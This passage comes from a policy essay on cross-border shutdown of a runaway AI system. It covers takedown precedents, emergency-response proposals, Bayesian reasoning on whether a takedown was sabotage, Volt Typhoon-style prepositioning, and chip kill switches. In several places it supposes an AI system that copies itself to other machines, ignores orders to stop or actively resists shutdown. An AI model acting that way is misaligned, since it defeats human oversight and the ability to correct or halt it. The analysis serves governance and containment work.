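| Emotet, January 2021 | About 700 | Canada, France, Germany, Lithuania, Netherlands, Ukraine, United Kingdom, United States |
| Endgame, May 2024 | Over 100 | Denmark, France, Germany, Netherlands, Ukraine, United Kingdom, United States |
| Endgame, May 2025 | Over 300 | Canada, Denmark, France, Germany, Netherlands, United Kingdom, United States |
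| Endgame, June 2026 | 326 | Belgium, Canada, Denmark, France, Germany, Netherlands, United Kingdom, United States |

The repeated phases also show that taking machines offline does not always stop a program for good. Police targeted the malicious programs Bumblebee and Trickbot in 2024 and again in 2025. An AI system that had copied itself elsewhere could also return.

### Why the police could cooperate

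Cooperation was possible because the participating governments wanted the same result. Emotet had victims in many countries, its operators were private criminals, and no participating government depended on its servers. The countries also already had treaties, courts and liaison officers in place. Most were allies or close partners, and neither Russia nor China appears among the participants. Where the police lacked local help, they achieved less. In May 2025 the German authorities planned to put 18 suspects on the EU's most-wanted list, which suggests they could not simply ask another government to make the arrests.

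Two friendly countries could see an AI emergency fairly similarly, since a runaway AI system in Denmark would worry the Danish government as much as the Swedish one. If the countries are rivals, the host might see the AI system as a national asset and the other country as the one most eager to see it fail.

The long preparation is a less serious objection than it seems, because A and B might already know which building is involved. Police needed two years because Emotet's operators had hidden hundreds of servers around the world. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* describes shutting down an AI system confined to data centers as technically fairly straightforward. If the system had spread to personal computers, it is unclear whether anyone could shut it down.

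### Proposals for AI emergencies

Most plans for loss of control focus on what governments and companies should do at home. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that companies be required to explain, before releasing an advanced AI system, why it does not threaten national security. If anything weakened one of those claims, the company would have to report it as an incident within 24 hours. A government agency would then coordinate emergency containment if needed. Under such a regime, B might learn about the danger before A did.

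*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) argues that China's unified national emergency system, which dates from the early 2000s, could provide a foundation for managing AI risks. A Chinese standards body has also acknowledged that loss of control of AI could be catastrophic. Chinese officials would therefore have some basis for taking a foreign warning seriously, although having an emergency system does not show that they could stop a particular AI in time.

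In a RAND report, Somani and colleagues found that governments lack a common framework for analyzing and responding to loss of control. They recommend a shared definition, agreed detection criteria, better tracking of computing resources and more international coordination. They also recommend that AI developers write escalation protocols and practice them regularly. These measures would help A and B recognize the same emergency, but recommending coordination doesn't settle who may order a shutdown in another country.

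Gruetzemacher goes further and proposes agreements, negotiated in advance, for simultaneous shutdowns in several countries. He compares the shutdowns to circuit breakers, which automatically halt trading when a stock market falls too fast. He intends them mainly for accidental loss of control, in which AI systems interact too quickly for people to intervene. If an AI system is actively resisting, he favors deliberate steps of increasing severity, which governments would keep in place until they had verified that the threat was gone. He warns that a response to a system that has spread across borders will need "either coordination or unilateral violations of other nations' sovereignty." But his framework leaves out geopolitics, detection and verification, which A and B would be most likely to disagree about.

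Chatham House (2026), a London think tank, wants governments to draft "off-the-shelf" agreements, including red lines, that they could adopt quickly in a crisis. It would give AI safety institutes, the public bodies that study AI risks, a formal role in responding to emergencies. It also proposes protocols that international organizations could activate without waiting for states to agree. Such a protocol could start the flow of information, but an international organization can't normally order an operator in B to turn off its machines.

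Another proposal, in Just Security, is a network of national AI safety institutes, including China's, that would be bound to share incident data within 24 to 48 hours. It would build on existing bodies because a new international agency could take a decade to establish. Speakers at a 2026 summit session covered in Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* also discussed an international incident-response center. Either could give B advice from a source other than A, but a deadline of one or two days would be too long if A expects the emergency to turn catastrophic within hours.

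A broader treaty could require B itself to act. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) proposes halting dangerous advances in AI while keeping current, safe uses available. The proposal aims at prevention, but if B had joined such an agreement, it could shut down a forbidden project to keep its own promise rather than to give in to a rival.

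### When the host will not or cannot act

B's ministers may not believe what A tells them. Stix and colleagues worry that, without a clear definition of loss of control, people will "cry wolf" over lesser events and make the danger seem speculative. Agreed thresholds and joint exercises would make disbelief less likely, because B's experts could test A's evidence against standards they had helped write. These measures would not help much if the crucial evidence were too secret to share.

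Delay is easier to prepare for. B can pass a law that allows an emergency shutdown, keep an official on duty with the authority to order one, and have operators maintain a current list of tenants. Without such a law, ministers could spend the available hours asking lawyers whether they may give the order. Drills would also reveal problems, such as a military system that nobody knows how to move.

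B may believe the warning and still refuse. It would bear the losses from the shutdown, while other countries might face much of the danger. A could offer to pay for the lost computing time, which might satisfy a commercial operator but probably not a government that thinks the AI system will determine its future power.

B's suspicion of a trick would be hardest to overcome if the AI system was one of its best, and the investigation might also expose details of B's technology. A host-led shutdown gives B some protection because it keeps the machines and can restart them if the warning proves false. But a delay of a few weeks could matter in a close race, and B's leaders would know that A was aware of this.

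The problem is worse if B's own government lost control of the AI system. The officials responsible for checking A's evidence would then be investigating themselves, and might hide the failure or insist that they could fix it without stopping the project. An agreement made in advance could require outside inspection, but B would still control access to the building.

A willing host might also be unable to end the danger alone. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes stopping one component from stopping the wider process it belongs to, since other systems and people may already have acted on an AI system's output. If copies of the AI system were running in several countries, the other governments would have to act at about the same time as the host.

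If B refuses, A must either accept the danger or act alone. If it acts alone, the request might already have leaked and given someone time to move the AI system, and B's ministers would probably be angrier because they had already said no. But they would know which machines A had wanted to stop and what reason it had given, so they would have at least one explanation for the outage other than an invasion.

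## Whether a host can tell an emergency takedown from sabotage

Suppose state A, acting alone, disables data centers in state B, admits it, and says it was stopping a runaway AI system. B no longer has to guess who disabled the machines, which may otherwise be hard to establish, but it still has to decide whether A's reason is true. If it isn't, A may be planning more sabotage.

### Why the two acts look alike

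An intruder sent to stop a runaway AI system would halt the program, lock or delete the model's weights and try to prevent a restart. A saboteur who wanted to set back the host's AI research would do the same. Both would probably pick the same target too, because the AI systems most able to cause grave harm tend to be the most capable ones, which a rival would most like to see fail.

A also gains whether the takedown is an emergency measure or sabotage. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* describes a model from the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratory in which two countries each try to build up their own AI resources and degrade the other's. The model is qualitative and the researchers call its forecasts notional, but its basic point is hard to dispute. If A's AI program keeps running while B's is idle, A pulls ahead,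 whether or not anyone in A's government wanted that. So B learns little about A's purpose from the fact that A benefited.

### What B could observe

American intelligence analysts faced a similar problem during the Cold War. Ramsey and Boerner's *Study in Indications Methodology* distinguishes tactical warning, in which devices detect an attack already in motion, from strategic warning, in which analysts estimate an enemy's intentions from a mass of hard-to-quantify evidence. An alarm in a data hall resembles tactical warning, and B's analysts would need more evidence to judge why the hall shut down.

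| What B can observe | Fits an emergency | Fits sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of target | One AI system, even if it has little strategic value | B's best AI systems, perhaps several at once |
| Other disruption at the same time | None outside the building | Outages at other laboratories, chip plants or military sites |
| Military movements | A's forces keep to their routine | A's forces move toward B |
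| B's own logs | The AI system was copying itself or ignoring orders to stop | The AI system was behaving normally |
| A's own comparable systems | A pauses them | A keeps them running |
| What happens afterwards | A helps the other tenants recover and stops there | A strikes again or exploits its lead |

The choice of target is most informative when the AI system is mediocre. Few saboteurs would risk a crisis to disable a customer-service program, so if A did that, it probably had a reason other than sabotage. If A disabled B's most advanced model, B would learn almost nothing from the choice. The loss of the army's logistics software would also be ambiguous, because A may not have known that it ran in the same building.

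Calm elsewhere is good evidence against an invasion, but it does much less to distinguish sabotage from an emergency takedown. A saboteur who only wanted to win the AI race would also leave B's radars alone and keep its troops at home. Military movements can mislead too, because a government that had just carried out an honest takedown might put its forces on alert for fear of retaliation.

B's own logs are probably the best evidence, because B doesn't have to take A's word for them. They might show that the AI system had copied itself to other machines or kept running after its operators told it to stop. But an intruder who could halt the system might also be able to alter the logs on the same machines. Records the intruder never reached, such as those of a telecoms company that carried the system's traffic, would be more convincing. Even in a real emergency, the logs might show nothing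 alarming if A had acted early enough.

A's later behavior could be very informative, but it comes too late for B's decisions in the first hours. It can also be misleading. *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder 2026) points out that a state whose power is growing has a reason to behave well while others can still stop it. American observers had this difficulty with China in the early 2000s. China cooperated with US-led institutions, but even a hostile China would have done so to avoid opposition while its economy grew. If A expected AI to make it much stronger within a few years, B would have the same difficulty interpreting months of good behavior from A.

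### Cheap talk and costly signals

Political scientists call a statement "cheap talk" if the speaker loses nothing by making it. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) shows why such a statement can fail to convince even when the speaker is honest. In his model, one state can seize part of something that both states want, and the other can announce beforehand what it would fight to keep. If the second state loses nothing by making the announcement, it will announce whatever leads to the smallest seizure, regardless of how willing it is to fight. The first state knows this, so it ignores the announcement.

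Fearon's example is July 1914. On 21 July the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia could not tolerate Austrian military measures against Serbia. The warning was accurate, but it had little effect in Berlin, where the secretary of state had written three days earlier that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg." German leaders knew that Russia would issue such warnings whether it meant them or not. B has the same reason to discount A's explanation.

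Robert Jervis drew a similar distinction in a 1970 book. According to Snyder's 2000 profile *Robert Jervis*, he separated signals that a state can send "on the cheap" from indices, which are too costly or too much a part of the state's basic character to fake. Researchers now usually speak of cheap talk and costly signals. A costly signal shows intent because a state with the opposite intent would find it costly to imitate. Yoder stresses that the cost to a dishonest state is what matters, so a signal can be convincing even if it costs an honest state nothing.

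Some scholars think statements count for more than this. *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager 2010) presents a model in which even cheap talk by an adversary can change what a state believes about the adversary's intentions. A threatened state in the model can respond by arming, finding allies or striking first, so a government that might provoke these responses has a reason to choose its words carefully. This helps explain why a threat might be credible, but it applies less to reassurances, since A risks little by saying that it meant no harm. A reassurance would be more credible if A also said which account ran the AI system, when the system began copying itself and where the copies went, because B could check each claim and a false one would damage A's case.

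*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) describes two ways a government can make a signal costly. It can sink costs, by bearing them immediately, or tie its hands, by arranging to bear them later if it breaks its word. CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, applied these ideas to AI in 2023 and included two more types. A state bears "installment costs" over time, as when it submits to continuing checks on its AI systems or accounts for the chips in its data centers. It bears "reducible costs" at the start but can partly recover them later.

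These signals may be too weak if the prize is large. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They conclude that sunk costs are poorly suited to this, because they are the same for an aggressive state as for a restrained one, and the aggressive state has even more to gain from calming its rivals. Installment costs have the same weakness. Tying hands works only if the penalty exceeds the gain from cheating, and voters may not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary. Patell and Guest consider reducible costs more promising. For example, a state could place assets in escrow and forfeit them if it broke its commitment.

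The hardest case is a state on its way to lasting dominance. A single takedown would usually gain A a few months at most, so a much smaller cost than in that case might deter a saboteur. Compensation equal to a week of lost computing would still give B little reason to believe the takedown was an emergency measure, because a saboteur would gladly pay that for a six-month lead.

If A, the state that disabled B's data centers, also pauses its own AI systems, it gives up some or all of the lead a saboteur would want. If the takedown delays B's program by six months and A pauses its own for six months, A gains no lead. If A pauses for only two weeks, it still gains more than five months. B should therefore compare the length and scope of A's pause with the delay to its own program, and give little weight to A's announcement of the pause.

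Honest governments might also refuse to pause. Yoder argues that reassuring another state is harder than making a credible threat, partly because the available signals often weaken the honest state's security. A might rely on its AI systems to defend its networks, or fear that a third country would overtake it. It might also have good evidence that its systems were safe. If A does not pause, B should therefore be more suspicious, but this does not prove sabotage.

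### How B's belief might change

The effect of each piece of evidence depends on how much likelier it would be in an emergency than in sabotage. Suppose that B's analysts start with a 10 percent belief in an emergency and a 90 percent belief in sabotage, which are odds of 1 to 9. For each new piece of evidence, they can apply Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief:

New odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence in an emergency ÷ chance of the evidence in sabotage)

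The numbers below are illustrative, since there are no past cases from which to estimate them.

| What B learns | Likelier in an emergency by a factor of | Odds of emergency to sabotage | Belief in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | – | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| A says it was an emergency | 1 | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| A pauses its own systems | 6 | 6 to 9 | 40% |
| B confirms evidence of the danger itself | 10 | 60 to 9 | About 87% |

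A's statement alone doesn't change B's view, because A would make it whether the takedown was an emergency measure or sabotage. The pause makes an emergency seem much more plausible to B, but B still thinks sabotage is likelier. Only the evidence that B confirms for itself makes an emergency the more likely explanation.

B can also learn from a missing signal. Suppose A pauses its systems in 60 percent of emergencies and 10 percent of sabotage cases, which would give the factor of 6 for the pause. A would then fail to pause in 40 percent of emergencies and 90 percent of sabotage cases, so if B saw no pause, its estimate of the probability of an emergency would fall from 10 percent to just under 5 percent.

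Even an 87 percent probability that the takedown was an emergency measure might not be enough for B to relax. If B treated any sabotage as the start of an attack, the remaining 13 percent would be well above the 1 in 21 threshold for going on alert in the earlier example. One more piece of evidence, three times as likely in an emergency as in sabotage, would lower the probability of sabotage to that threshold. But 13 percent is far below the 50 percent at which the same reasoning began to favor a strike, so B could reasonably keep its forces on alert while ruling out retaliation.

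### When the evidence overlaps or A can fake it

Multiplying the two factors is correct only if the pieces of evidence are independent once B assumes a particular explanation. For example, saboteurs who pause their own systems must be no more likely than other saboteurs to plant false evidence in B's logs. That may well be untrue, because a saboteur careful enough to stage a pause might also be careful enough to tamper with the logs.

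Suppose B would find convincing evidence of danger in 80 percent of emergencies and 8 percent of all sabotage cases, which gives the factor of 10. But suppose it would find such evidence in 40 percent of the sabotage cases where the saboteur also staged a pause. Once B has seen the pause, the evidence in the logs is only twice as likely in an emergency as in sabotage. That evidence raises the odds of an emergency from 6:9 to 12:9, so the probability B gives to an emergency reaches about 57 percent instead of 87.

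Faking can weaken the evidence even more. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) uses the term "fakeability" for how easily someone can send a signal without performing the act it stands for. If A could announce a pause and secretly keep its systems running, a saboteur would be as likely to announce one as an honest government. The factor of 6 would fall to 1, and B would reach only about 53 percent even with reliable evidence from its own logs. If a saboteur could fake the logs just as easily, B would stay at 10 percent, however many reassuring facts it collected.

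Even if A's pause were real, B would have to discount it if B knew that A could have faked one. To be sure the pause was real, B would need to confirm that A's known AI systems had stopped and that A had no secret ones. Patell and Guest think a similar pair of claims, about what a country's AI systems are able and willing to do, would both be difficult to verify. Ruling out secret systems might require tracking large amounts of computing power throughout the country, and few governments would allow a rival to do that at short notice.

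### How talk of sabotage lowers the starting belief

The result also depends heavily on B's initial belief. If B first put the chance of an emergency at 2 percent instead of 10, the same pause and confirmed evidence would raise it only to about 55 percent. Starting from 1 percent, it would rise to about 38 percent, and B would still think sabotage more likely. A rival with a long record of intrusions would face this low initial belief even if it had never mentioned AI.

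Published proposals for sabotage are one reason B might start low. In the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume* (early 2024), the law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen consider whether the United States could lawfully sabotage the data China uses to develop AI. Their main example is data poisoning, which means corrupting the data a model learns from. They argue that such operations would probably not count as a use of force, and that carefully designed ones need not break any other rule of international law. They add that they are "not advocating for such actions."

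Despite that disclaimer, the article gives Chinese officials some reason to be suspicious of an American takedown. The authors find that Chinese AI research is very unlikely to amount to an armed attack on the United States, so Washington could not claim self-defense, but they still think some sabotage would be lawful. They treat peacetime sabotage as a familiar tool of statecraft and give examples from the Cold War. They discuss using it to slow a competitor, and do not require that the Chinese AI be dangerous.

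Still, the article on its own should lower B's starting belief only slightly, because two professors don't speak for the American government, and poisoning data, which is meant to go unnoticed, is very different from visibly disabling a data center. But B may also know of the CNAS report on stopping a Chinese AI project, and of MAIM, whose supporters, according to *Against racing to AGI*, consider sabotage much cheaper than a massive investment in an AI race. B would find sabotage the more familiar explanation because there is no comparable record of emergency takedowns.

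B's ministers may also overreact to such proposals. Jervis found that decision-makers tend to see what they expect to see and overestimate how much of the harm their opponents cause is intentional. A minister who expected sabotage might dismiss the evidence in the logs as forged and the pause as a trick. The calculation assumes that B weighs each piece of evidence fairly, so it probably understates how much a low starting belief would matter.

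### When A has both motives

A's government might disable B's AI system both to prevent a disaster and to weaken a rival. One minister might fear the system while another welcomes the advantage over B. Even officials who sincerely feared a disaster might act sooner because the system belonged to a rival. They might disable B's system if they saw a 20 percent chance of disaster, but wait for 60 percent before disabling one of their own.

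B could not detect this bias from its logs. Suppose B divides its initial 10 percent equally between a sincere emergency, in which A would have treated its own AI system the same way, and an opportunistic one, in which the danger was real but A acted partly because it wanted the lead. If B confirms the danger, the probability of an emergency of either kind rises to about 53 percent, slightly above that of sabotage. But the evidence is equally likely in both kinds of emergency, so B should still consider them equally probable. Whether A treats its own systems the same way is better evidence of which kind B faces, because an opportunist would be reluctant to give up the lead.

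A would also have a reason to obscure its motives. Yoder notes that it is often hard to tell which issue motivates a state's behavior, and that a state with hostile aims will try to pass off its unfriendly acts as being about something that matters less to the other side. A could say the takedown was only about public safety even if it also cared about the AI race.

B would also have to consider whether A would do this again. *Rationalist Explanations for War* identifies a second obstacle to peaceful agreements, that states may be unable to commit to keeping their promises. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies this to advanced AI and describes it as a more serious source of war than secrecy about strength and resolve. If A acted on mixed motives and gained from it, B might expect A to declare another emergency as soon as B's program recovered. B could ask A to hold back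 its own program for as long as B's stayed offline. But even A's most sincere ministers might refuse, since a third country could use the time to overtake them both.

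## Whether access kept for emergencies looks like preparation for attack

B may discover A's intrusion long before A has an emergency to cite as the reason. Breaking into a well-defended network can take months, while A may have only hours to stop a runaway AI system. If A wants to be able to stop such a system by hacking, it has to break in beforehand and keep its access. This is called prepositioning, and a state planning a war would do it too.

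While A is only keeping access for emergencies, the evidence that might support its explanation after a takedown does not exist yet. B's logs can't show an AI system copying itself, because every system in the data center is behaving normally. If A paused its own AI work, that would not prove anything about a danger that hasn't appeared.

A also doesn't know which data center it would need to disable in an emergency, so it may want access to many. Suppose B has 40 large data centers, A keeps access to all of them, and B has a 5 percent chance each year of finding any given foothold. If the discoveries are independent, the chance that B finds at least one within a year is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87 percent. B would then search its other data centers and probably find more. Even if 40 footholds were a sensible precaution against an unpredictable emergency, they would look to B like a plan to switch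 off the country's computing.

### Buchanan's cybersecurity dilemma

Buchanan's essay *The Cybersecurity Dilemma*, based on his 2017 book, explains why this problem affects almost any government that hacks. The cybersecurity dilemma is the security dilemma applied to network intrusions, where the victim cannot easily tell whether an intrusion is defensive or offensive.

He begins by arguing that a country that wants to do serious, targeted damage by hacking usually has to enter the target network in advance, study it, and sometimes test its code on a replica. By contrast, it can build a bomb at home and decide later where to drop it. *The Security Dilemma of Cyberspace* (Kello 2017), a review of the book, describes Nitro Zeus, an operation early in the Obama administration. American hackers entered Iran's financial, transport and air defense systems and its Fordo nuclear site in case talks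 over the nuclear program failed. Washington wanted the talks to succeed, but an Iranian official who found the intruders could not have known that.

Governments also break into foreign networks to defend their own. The US National Security Agency (NSA), for example, broke into computers that Chinese hackers were using and identified the hackers' past victims, planned targets and tools. An intrusion like this can be purely defensive, but according to Buchanan, the attacks that wiped computers at Saudi Aramco, Sony and the Sands casino company needed no more access than a defensive intrusion does. B would therefore have reason to worry even if it guessed A's purpose correctly, since A could later change its plans or get a new government.

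B's leaders still have to guess A's intentions. Buchanan expects their guess to depend on how much they trust the intruding state, how important the network is, and how dangerous they think hacking is in general. Kello adds that they may know as little about A's capabilities as about its intentions. B can count tanks near its border, but after finding one foothold it may not know what A's code could do or where else A has hidden it.

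### Why the usual remedies work poorly

In a roundtable on Buchanan's book *The Cybersecurity Dilemma*, Nye, Kollars and colleagues (2018) review the remedies he considered. Jervis thought the security dilemma was milder when defense is easier than attack. Buchanan doubts that this will ease fears soon, because mountains and oceans offer little protection from hackers, old computers often go unpatched, and many officials believe that the attacker has the advantage.

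States also cannot reassure each other by keeping to defensive tools, because the same intrusion can serve defense or attack. Arms control has a similar weakness, since inspectors can count missiles but not code. A could publish a doctrine that it would use its access only against runaway AI systems, but B could not check that A meant it. Some scholars hope democracy will help, because democratic governments are relatively open and seldom fight one another. Buchanan replies that a government convinced of its own good character may fail to see why others fear it. An acting state that thought it was protecting all of humanity could easily make that mistake.

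He recommends better basic security, more trust between the most capable states, and costly signals. For instance, a government could tell software companies about flaws it had kept secret for its own hackers. These measures would make B safer from A, but they would also take away A's emergency access. If B's operators repaired their systems, that might lock A out, and if A revealed the flaws it relied on, it would lose the means of a fast takedown.

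### Objections and replies

Beckerman argues that there is no cyber security dilemma. In an ordinary arms race, each state sees the other's tanks or missiles and builds more of its own. States can't see each other's cyber arsenals, and the tools in them don't last, so a rival has nothing definite to match. She treats American and Russian attempts to get into each other's electricity grids as normal competition.

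Kello sees the same fact, that cyber weapons are hard to measure, as a reason for more fear. The scholars disagree partly because they want to explain different things. Beckerman asks whether hacking sets off arms races and wars, and the record so far supports her view. But Buchanan's argument requires only a single intrusion into an important network at a bad moment, and B's officers don't need to measure A's arsenal to be alarmed by an intruder in the data center that runs their army's logistics.

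Beckerman also finds that people judge foreign hackers largely by whether they already see the hackers' country as an enemy. If B is a friend, its ministers may forgive the intrusion, but A probably doesn't need secret access because it can ask them to shut the AI system down. A needs secret access most when B is a rival that might refuse, but a rival is also the most likely to see that access as preparation for war.

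Jon Lindsay, a political scientist who took part in the roundtable, accepts much of Buchanan's account of hacking but doubts that it leads to war. He thinks a state with good access may prefer to keep using it for spying. He also notes that Washington and Moscow spied on each other aggressively throughout the Cold War and learned from it what the other cared about. A state that discovered an intrusion might even back down if it learned that its rival would have a decisive advantage in a war.

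Buchanan answered with the case of Solar Sunrise, in which hackers got into American military networks in 1998. Senior officials feared that Iraq was preparing a crippling attack, but the hackers turned out to be three teenagers and a 20-year-old. Kello notes that the intrusion reached the military's logistics systems. That put the officials in much the same position as B's duty officer. Their mistake supports Buchanan, but Lindsay could reply that the United States did not attack Iraq over it. Buchanan still worries that officials would be less patient if they made the same mistake during a crisis.

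Two other reviewers in Nye and colleagues question where the fear comes from. Rebecca Slayton thinks it makes little sense to say that cyberspace in general favors attackers, because the balance depends on who is attacking whom. She adds that military agencies seeking money and companies selling security benefit from alarm. Buchanan agrees about the balance but says that leaders' beliefs matter more than the facts. Nina Kollars objects that Buchanan concentrates on states, although many skilled hackers work for several employers or for none, which leaves a victim less sure whom to punish.

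### Volt Typhoon

The best-documented discovery of this kind of access concerns Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group. TRT World's *US, allies, Microsoft allege attacks by China-backed cyber actor* covers the first public warning, in May 2023. Microsoft said the group had entered critical infrastructure in Guam, a Pacific island with important American bases. The company had "moderate confidence" that the hackers were developing the ability to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis.

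By February 2024 the American government was more certain. CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, a joint advisory by the US civilian cybersecurity agency, the NSA and the FBI, confirmed intrusions at several organizations, mainly in communications, energy, transport and water. The hackers had kept access to some of them for at least five years. The agencies had "high confidence" that the hackers wanted to be able to disrupt physical systems.

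They inferred this mostly from what the hackers did after getting in. Spies normally take information, but once Volt Typhoon had stolen administrators' passwords, it did little except learn about the network. It returned to the same victims over several years to collect fresh passwords, in one case probably copying the password database from three servers over four years. It also tried to reach the systems that control physical equipment. CISA warned that such access could let the hackers interfere with server-room cooling and with energy and water controls.

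Intruders preparing for an AI emergency would probably behave in much the same way. A would not need to steal B's data, but it would need working passwords for years and a way to stop the machines, perhaps through the cooling or the power supply. By the American agencies' reasoning, A would look less like a spy and more like a state preparing to attack. Trying to avoid cutting off other tenants could make A look even worse, because it would have to learn which machines they used, and B's investigators might find that A had mapped the army's logistics software.

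American officials have not treated every long-term intrusion as preparation for attack. In August 2025 CISA and its partners described another Chinese campaign for lasting access to critical infrastructure around the world as espionage. CyberScoop's *Officials disrupt Chinese espionage operation that hit multiple federal agencies* reports a similar judgment in August 2026 about a group whose targets included utilities and hospitals. Neither the target nor the length of an intrusion is enough to establish its purpose. Officials cited in McLaughlin's *A breakthrough for the group on the trail of Chinese hackers* (2026) say that even Volt Typhoon's targets are useful for gathering intelligence as well as for causing damage. The agencies' inference about Volt Typhoon is reasonable, but they drew it from the group's behavior, and B would also have only behavior to judge from.

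China denied the American claims. *FBI*, an early 2024 report in the Slovenian newspaper Slovenske novice, describes a foreign ministry spokesman calling them extremely irresponsible and accusing the United States of carrying out cyberattacks itself. Beijing called the affair a politically motivated disinformation campaign. In April 2025, however, the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials had come close to admitting the intrusions at a private meeting in Geneva the previous December, and that the Americans there took their remarks as a warning about Taiwan. A would also be tempted to deny its access if B found it. If A later used other footholds and said that it had always kept them for emergencies, B might doubt this because of the earlier denial.

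The campaign has continued. In October 2026 Black Lotus Labs, the research arm of the American telecoms company Lumen, described Silent Train, a network through which Volt Typhoon reached its most sensitive targets. The hackers routed each session through a new chain of hijacked routers and other devices, with as many as six between them and the victim, according to Help Net Security's *Volt Typhoon targeted enterprise control planes via ever-changing “Silent Train” relay network* (2026). They often targeted one organization at a time, and in several cases erased or altered logs. Over three years, the researchers' monitoring led to hundreds of warnings to victims. The hackers concentrated on Hawaii, California and Texas, which have major bases and communications sites, and the researchers considered this consistent with prepositioning. The researchers cautioned that they had not seen all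 of the group's activity, according to The Vanguard USA's *Black Lotus Labs details Volt Typhoon's Silent Train network* (2026).

The United States has responded with public accusations, advice to operators and technical operations. In December 2023 the FBI disrupted an earlier network of hijacked routers, but Volt Typhoon was already building its replacement. *CISA, UK NCSC Warn of China-Linked Covert Cyber Networks in New Advisory* (Jamison, 2026) summarizes another warning about such networks, which American and British agencies issued in April 2026. So a powerful host found what it firmly believed were preparations for an attack and did not use force, which is evidence for Beckerman and Lindsay's argument. But the case does not show how American officials would interpret the footholds if cooling were failing in a server room while Chinese ships surrounded Taiwan.

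### Shutdown functions in AI chips

If a chip were openly built with a shutdown function, A would not need to break in to disable it. B could know about the function before buying the chip and decide whether to accept it. China's response to a suspected shutdown function shows how a host might react even when none has been confirmed.

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned the American chipmaker Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, an AI chip which Nvidia had designed for China to comply with American export rules. The regulator said that American AI experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technologies as mature, and told the company to explain itself and hand over documents. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors that would let anyone reach or control them remotely. In August its chief security officer added that the chips had no kill switches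 and should not have them, because hackers could exploit them.

Beijing had some reason to ask. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that in May American lawmakers had introduced the Chip Security Act, which called for location checks on advanced chips to catch smugglers, and that the White House endorsed exploring such checks in July. In one method, a server at a known place sends the chip a signal, the chip replies with proof of its identity, and the delay shows how far away the chip could be at most. A signal travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond in optical fiber, so a 10-millisecond round trip means the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometers away. A would learn roughly where a chip was but not what was running on it.

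Early versions of the bill would also have had officials assess whether chips needed further mechanisms, including a kill switch, according to Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*. In early March 2026, the advocacy group FDD Action (2026) still listed an official study of possible "enhancements" among the bill's provisions. Later that month, a House committee voted 42 to 0 for a version that did not require companies to include location tracking or remote shutdown, ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* reports. A June text from the House Rules Committee (2026) allowed for rules under which companies would report chips whose location they could not confirm.

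The bill was close to passing in early December 2026. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reports that congressional leaders had agreed to include it in the annual defense bill, which both houses still had to approve. The measure would make the Commerce Department require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. The Trump administration had not endorsed it as of November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

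On 30 November, Nvidia said that specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to install its Fleet Intelligence software so that American officials could check where the companies' chips were. The software sends readings from the servers to an Nvidia cloud service, and TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) describes it as open source and read-only. It already covers more than 100,000 chips, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, writes that the software cannot disable a chip, and Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026) cites Nvidia's statement that its chips have no remote shutdown mechanism.

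A host can inspect open-source software, but proving that a chip with billions of transistors contains no hidden function is much harder. China's regulator was also worried about American power over Chinese computing, not about emergencies. It still responded more mildly than many hosts might on discovering an intruder. No machine had stopped at the time, and the regulator called in a company and asked for documents.

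### Who should hold the switch

The arrangements in the table differ in who can stop the machines. Only secret access is known to exist today. Nvidia can see where some chips are but says it cannot turn them off, so both kinds of built-in shutdown are hypothetical.

| Arrangement | Speed in an emergency | What B can see beforehand | Potential for abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret access | Very fast, if B hasn't found it or repaired the flaw | Nothing, until it finds the intruder | A can spy or commit sabotage without anyone's agreement |
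| Shutdown held by the chip vendor | Fast, once the vendor agrees or its government orders it | That the function exists, if the vendor discloses it | The vendor's government, or a thief with its key, could stop chips in many countries |
| Shutdown that B helps control | As fast as B's approval | How the function works and each request to use it | B can block a justified shutdown |

Secret access is also less reliable than it looks. B may replace a server or change its passwords for ordinary reasons, and A could discover during an emergency that it had lost access. A disabling function in the AI chips would be more dependable and might do less collateral damage. B's fuel and ammunition software probably runs on conventional processors, so it could keep working when the AI chips stopped.

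If the vendor held the switch, B would have to trust a foreign company and the government that regulates it, which is already a concern with foreign cloud services. Sharing control by giving A and B a digital key each could reduce this concern, but they would have to decide whether one key was enough to use the switch.

Suppose governments A and B would each approve a shutdown in time in 80 percent of real emergencies, each government's key has a 2 percent chance of being stolen in a given year, and these chances are independent. If the chips need both keys, the shutdown works in 64 percent of emergencies, and thieves get both keys in only 0.04 percent of years. If either key is enough, the shutdown works in 96 percent of emergencies, but the chance that thieves get a usable key rises to almost 4 percent a year, and A can commit sabotage whenever it likes. The figures are invented, and real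 decisions would not be independent, since B might be most reluctant when A was most insistent.

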